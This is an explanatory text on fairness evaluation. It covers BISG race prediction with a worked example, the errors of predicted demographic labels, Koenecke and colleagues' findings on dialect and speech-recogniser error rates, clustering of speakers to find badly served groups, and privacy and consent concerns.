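US law generally prevents lenders from asking consumer credit applicants about their race, so lenders and regulators often predict it, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose an applicant has the surname Lee and lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black, 30% White, 5% Asian and 5% Hispanic. The national figures below come from census data in Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*.

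1. Look up the surname. Of Americans with the surname Lee, 43.8% are Asian, 37.3% White, 16.9% Black and 2% Hispanic.
2. Compare the neighbourhood with the country. Black people make up 12.4% of the population, so they are 4.84 times as common in this neighbourhood as in the country as a whole. The figure is 1 for Asian people, 0.45 for White people and 0.3 for Hispanic people.
3. Multiply the two sets of figures. This gives 81.8 for Black, 43.8 for Asian, 16.9 for White and 0.6 for Hispanic.
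4. Divide each result by their total, 143.1. The applicant has a 57% chance of being Black, 31% of being Asian, 12% of being White and less than 1% of being Hispanic.

The evaluator can use these probabilities directly or give the applicant a single label. Meta, which used BISG to look for racial disparities on its platforms, assigned a label if one group's probability exceeded 50%. That rule would label this applicant Black. If the applicant moved to a neighbourhood that was 90% White, 4% Black, 3% Asian and 3% Hispanic, the probability of being White would rise to 61% and the label would change to White.

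The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. This is often false. Among Asian Americans, for example, people with Vietnamese surnames and people with Indian surnames tend to live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that such patterns cause systematic errors, and that adding voter-record data on which surnames are common in each place reduces those errors.

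Prediction also works better for some groups than for others. Most people with the surname Rodriguez are Hispanic, but many Black and White Americans share the same surnames. Kozlowski and colleagues found that labeling authors of scientific papers only when the probability was high undercounted Black authors and overcounted White ones. *What's in a Name?* describes a test of name-based software on 19,924 authors of social science articles who had reported their own gender and race. The software got gender wrong for 43% of Chinese women and race wrong for 80% of Black people from highly educated families.

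*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Upturn, tested whether predictions are still useful despite such errors. It used self-reported demographic data from Uber users who had agreed to share it for research. Every method tested put many people in the wrong group, but the predictions still correctly showed which groups did worse on the outcomes examined. Bogen likewise concludes that predictions give useful evidence about the direction of a disparity.

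The size of the disparity is much less certain. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG's errors reduced the measured racial gap in small business loan approvals by 43%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7. But in the North Carolina insurance data, predicted race made the gap look larger. Even the direction isn't guaranteed. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves that predicted labels can't establish whether a system is fair without further assumptions about the errors.

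Public speech datasets don't include participants' names and addresses, so an evaluator might use software to predict race from the voice. This can exaggerate a gap in error rates, because the features that reveal a speaker's race can also cause the errors. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 100 White speakers, 15% wrong for 50 Black speakers whose speech has many features of African American English, and 5% wrong for 50 Black speakers whose speech has few. The true gap between Black and White speakers is 5 points. If the software labels only the Black speakers with many of these features as Black, the measured gap is 10 points.

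### Koenecke's study of five recognisers

In such a case, it would be better to measure the dialect itself. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) did this in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, when they tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers, matched by age, gender and length of recording. Error rates averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's the highest (45% and 23%). In 23% of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of White speakers, more than half the words were wrong on average.

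A linguist then listened to 150 recordings of Black speakers and counted features of African American English. Dialect density is the number of features divided by the number of words. In "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name", the linguist counted three pronunciation features and two grammar features in 13 words, so its density is 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38.

| Place | Speakers | Median word error rate | Average dialect density |
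|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 White | 18% | Not measured |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 White | 15% | Not measured |

Dialect density explains why the recognisers did almost as well in Rochester as in Sacramento, which the label "Black" cannot explain. It also fits the difference in error rates between Black men (41%, with a density of 0.13) and Black women (30%, with a density of 0.096).

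But the places differed in other ways. Researchers recorded the Princeville interviews on cassette in 2004, a decade or more before the others. Koenecke and colleagues think this is unlikely to have affected the main results, but poor sound could have raised the error rate in Princeville, where the dialect was strongest. All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the White speakers in California, so part of the racial gap could be regional.

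The five recognisers are now out of date, but newer models still show the gap on Fair-Speech. That dataset has no measure of dialect, so its labels can't show whether dialect is still the reason.

### What direct measures can miss

Dialect density depends on human judgement too. Two other linguists each rescored ten of the recordings, and their scores correlated with the original scores at 0.92 and 0.74. A correlation can be high even if one linguist counts twice as many features as another, and ten recordings are too few for a precise estimate. Some researchers also define dialect density differently, as the share of utterances that contain at least one feature, according to *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students*. By that measure, the sentence about Carolina Enterprise would score 1 instead of 0.38.

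Software can measure pitch (the frequency at which the vocal folds vibrate) and speech rate (usually words or syllables per second) more consistently. An evaluator could then test whether a recogniser makes more errors on low voices, including those of trans women, without guessing pitch from a gender label. But even if errors rise as pitch falls, pitch may not be the cause. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that recognisers do worse on men because men speak more informally, shorten more sounds and hesitate more often.

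Koenecke and colleagues also didn't identify which features of the sound caused the errors. They ruled out vocabulary as the main reason, because 98% to 99% of both groups' words appeared somewhere in the recognisers' output. The Black speakers' word sequences were also easier for language models to predict. On phrases with identical wording, the error rate of Microsoft's recogniser was still 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. This gap probably comes from pronunciation, rhythm or pitch, but the study didn't measure them separately.

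### Looking for badly served groups without labels

All these methods require the evaluator to decide in advance what to measure. Suppose a speech recogniser does badly on people who grew up speaking Cantonese and now live in Scotland. Few forms would have a category for them, but software that groups similar recordings might find them.

The software first turns each recording into a list of numbers that describe how the voice sounds. A method such as k-means then divides the speakers into a chosen number of clusters, grouping those with similar numbers. The evaluator calculates each cluster's error rate and listens to recordings from the worst one. Bogen describes a variant in which Amazon researchers predicted how well the Alexa voice assistant would work for each speaker and grouped speakers by that prediction. Developers can collect more training data from speakers like those in the worst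 clusters, even without knowing what those speakers have in common.

Grouping speakers into clusters with software can hide a real gap between demographic groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 speakers are Black, and a speech recogniser's word error rate is 2 percentage points higher for them than for the other speakers. If the software divides the speakers into ten clusters of 100, each with ten Black speakers, the gap raises every cluster's error rate by the same 0.2 points, so no cluster stands out.

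The clusters can also change when the evaluator chooses a different number of clusters or a different similarity measure. With many clusters, as with many intersectional groups, the worst one's high error rate may be due to chance. A cluster's high error rate also doesn't show whether its members belong to a group that discrimination law protects.

### Why evaluators might collect both

Direct measures often explain a failure better, but law and public debate are usually about groups such as women or Black people. New York City requires independent auditors of automated hiring tools to compare results by race and sex, including for combinations such as Black women, which an auditor can't do with dialect scores. Someone who finds that a speech recogniser does worse when dialect density is high should report it as a finding about dialect, not about Black people in general, because many Black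 people, like those in Rochester, use few features of the dialect.

An evaluator with both kinds of data can find out how much of a gap the direct measure explains. In the invented example above, the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong both for White speakers and for Black speakers who use few features of African American English, so dialect accounts for the whole gap. If it got 8% wrong for those Black speakers, the other 3 points would need another explanation, such as cheaper microphones. The evaluator would need ethnicity labels to detect that remaining difference and dialect scores to see that dialect mattered.

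An evaluator can collect both kinds of label without collecting both from everyone. Meta paid a panel of users to report their race, then used their answers to check how accurate BISG was on Meta's data. An evaluator with self-reported labels for thousands of speakers could pay a linguist to score a few hundred recordings, chosen from every group.

### Privacy and consent

Someone who records 45 voice commands may not realise that an evaluator could use them to estimate the speaker's age, first language or health. A consent form should therefore name the characteristics evaluators intend to measure, as well as the recordings and answers they will collect.

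Predicted labels are harder to justify, and Bogen points out that they can do harm whether they are right or wrong. For example, even a wrong guess that someone is gay or transgender may put them in danger. Asking permission would help, but few organisations do so before predicting race or gender, and the comparison could be distorted if some groups refused more often than others.

In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policies, mostly at technology companies. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had data on gender and age, but few outside employment and healthcare had data on race. Many companies were also reluctant to predict race, partly because people might use their legal right to see their data and discover labels they had never supplied.

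Technical protections reduce these risks but can make results less accurate. Meta encrypted its predicted labels, released only group totals, and added random noise so that nobody could work out an individual's race from the results. Such noise hardly affects results for a large group but can badly distort those for a small one. If it typically changes a count by three, 1,000 failures among 5,000 people still give a rate of about 20%, but 10 failures among 50 people could appear as anything from 14% to 26%. Storing labels separately from recordings, under a different team's control, protects people without adding noise, but only if the company follows its own rules.
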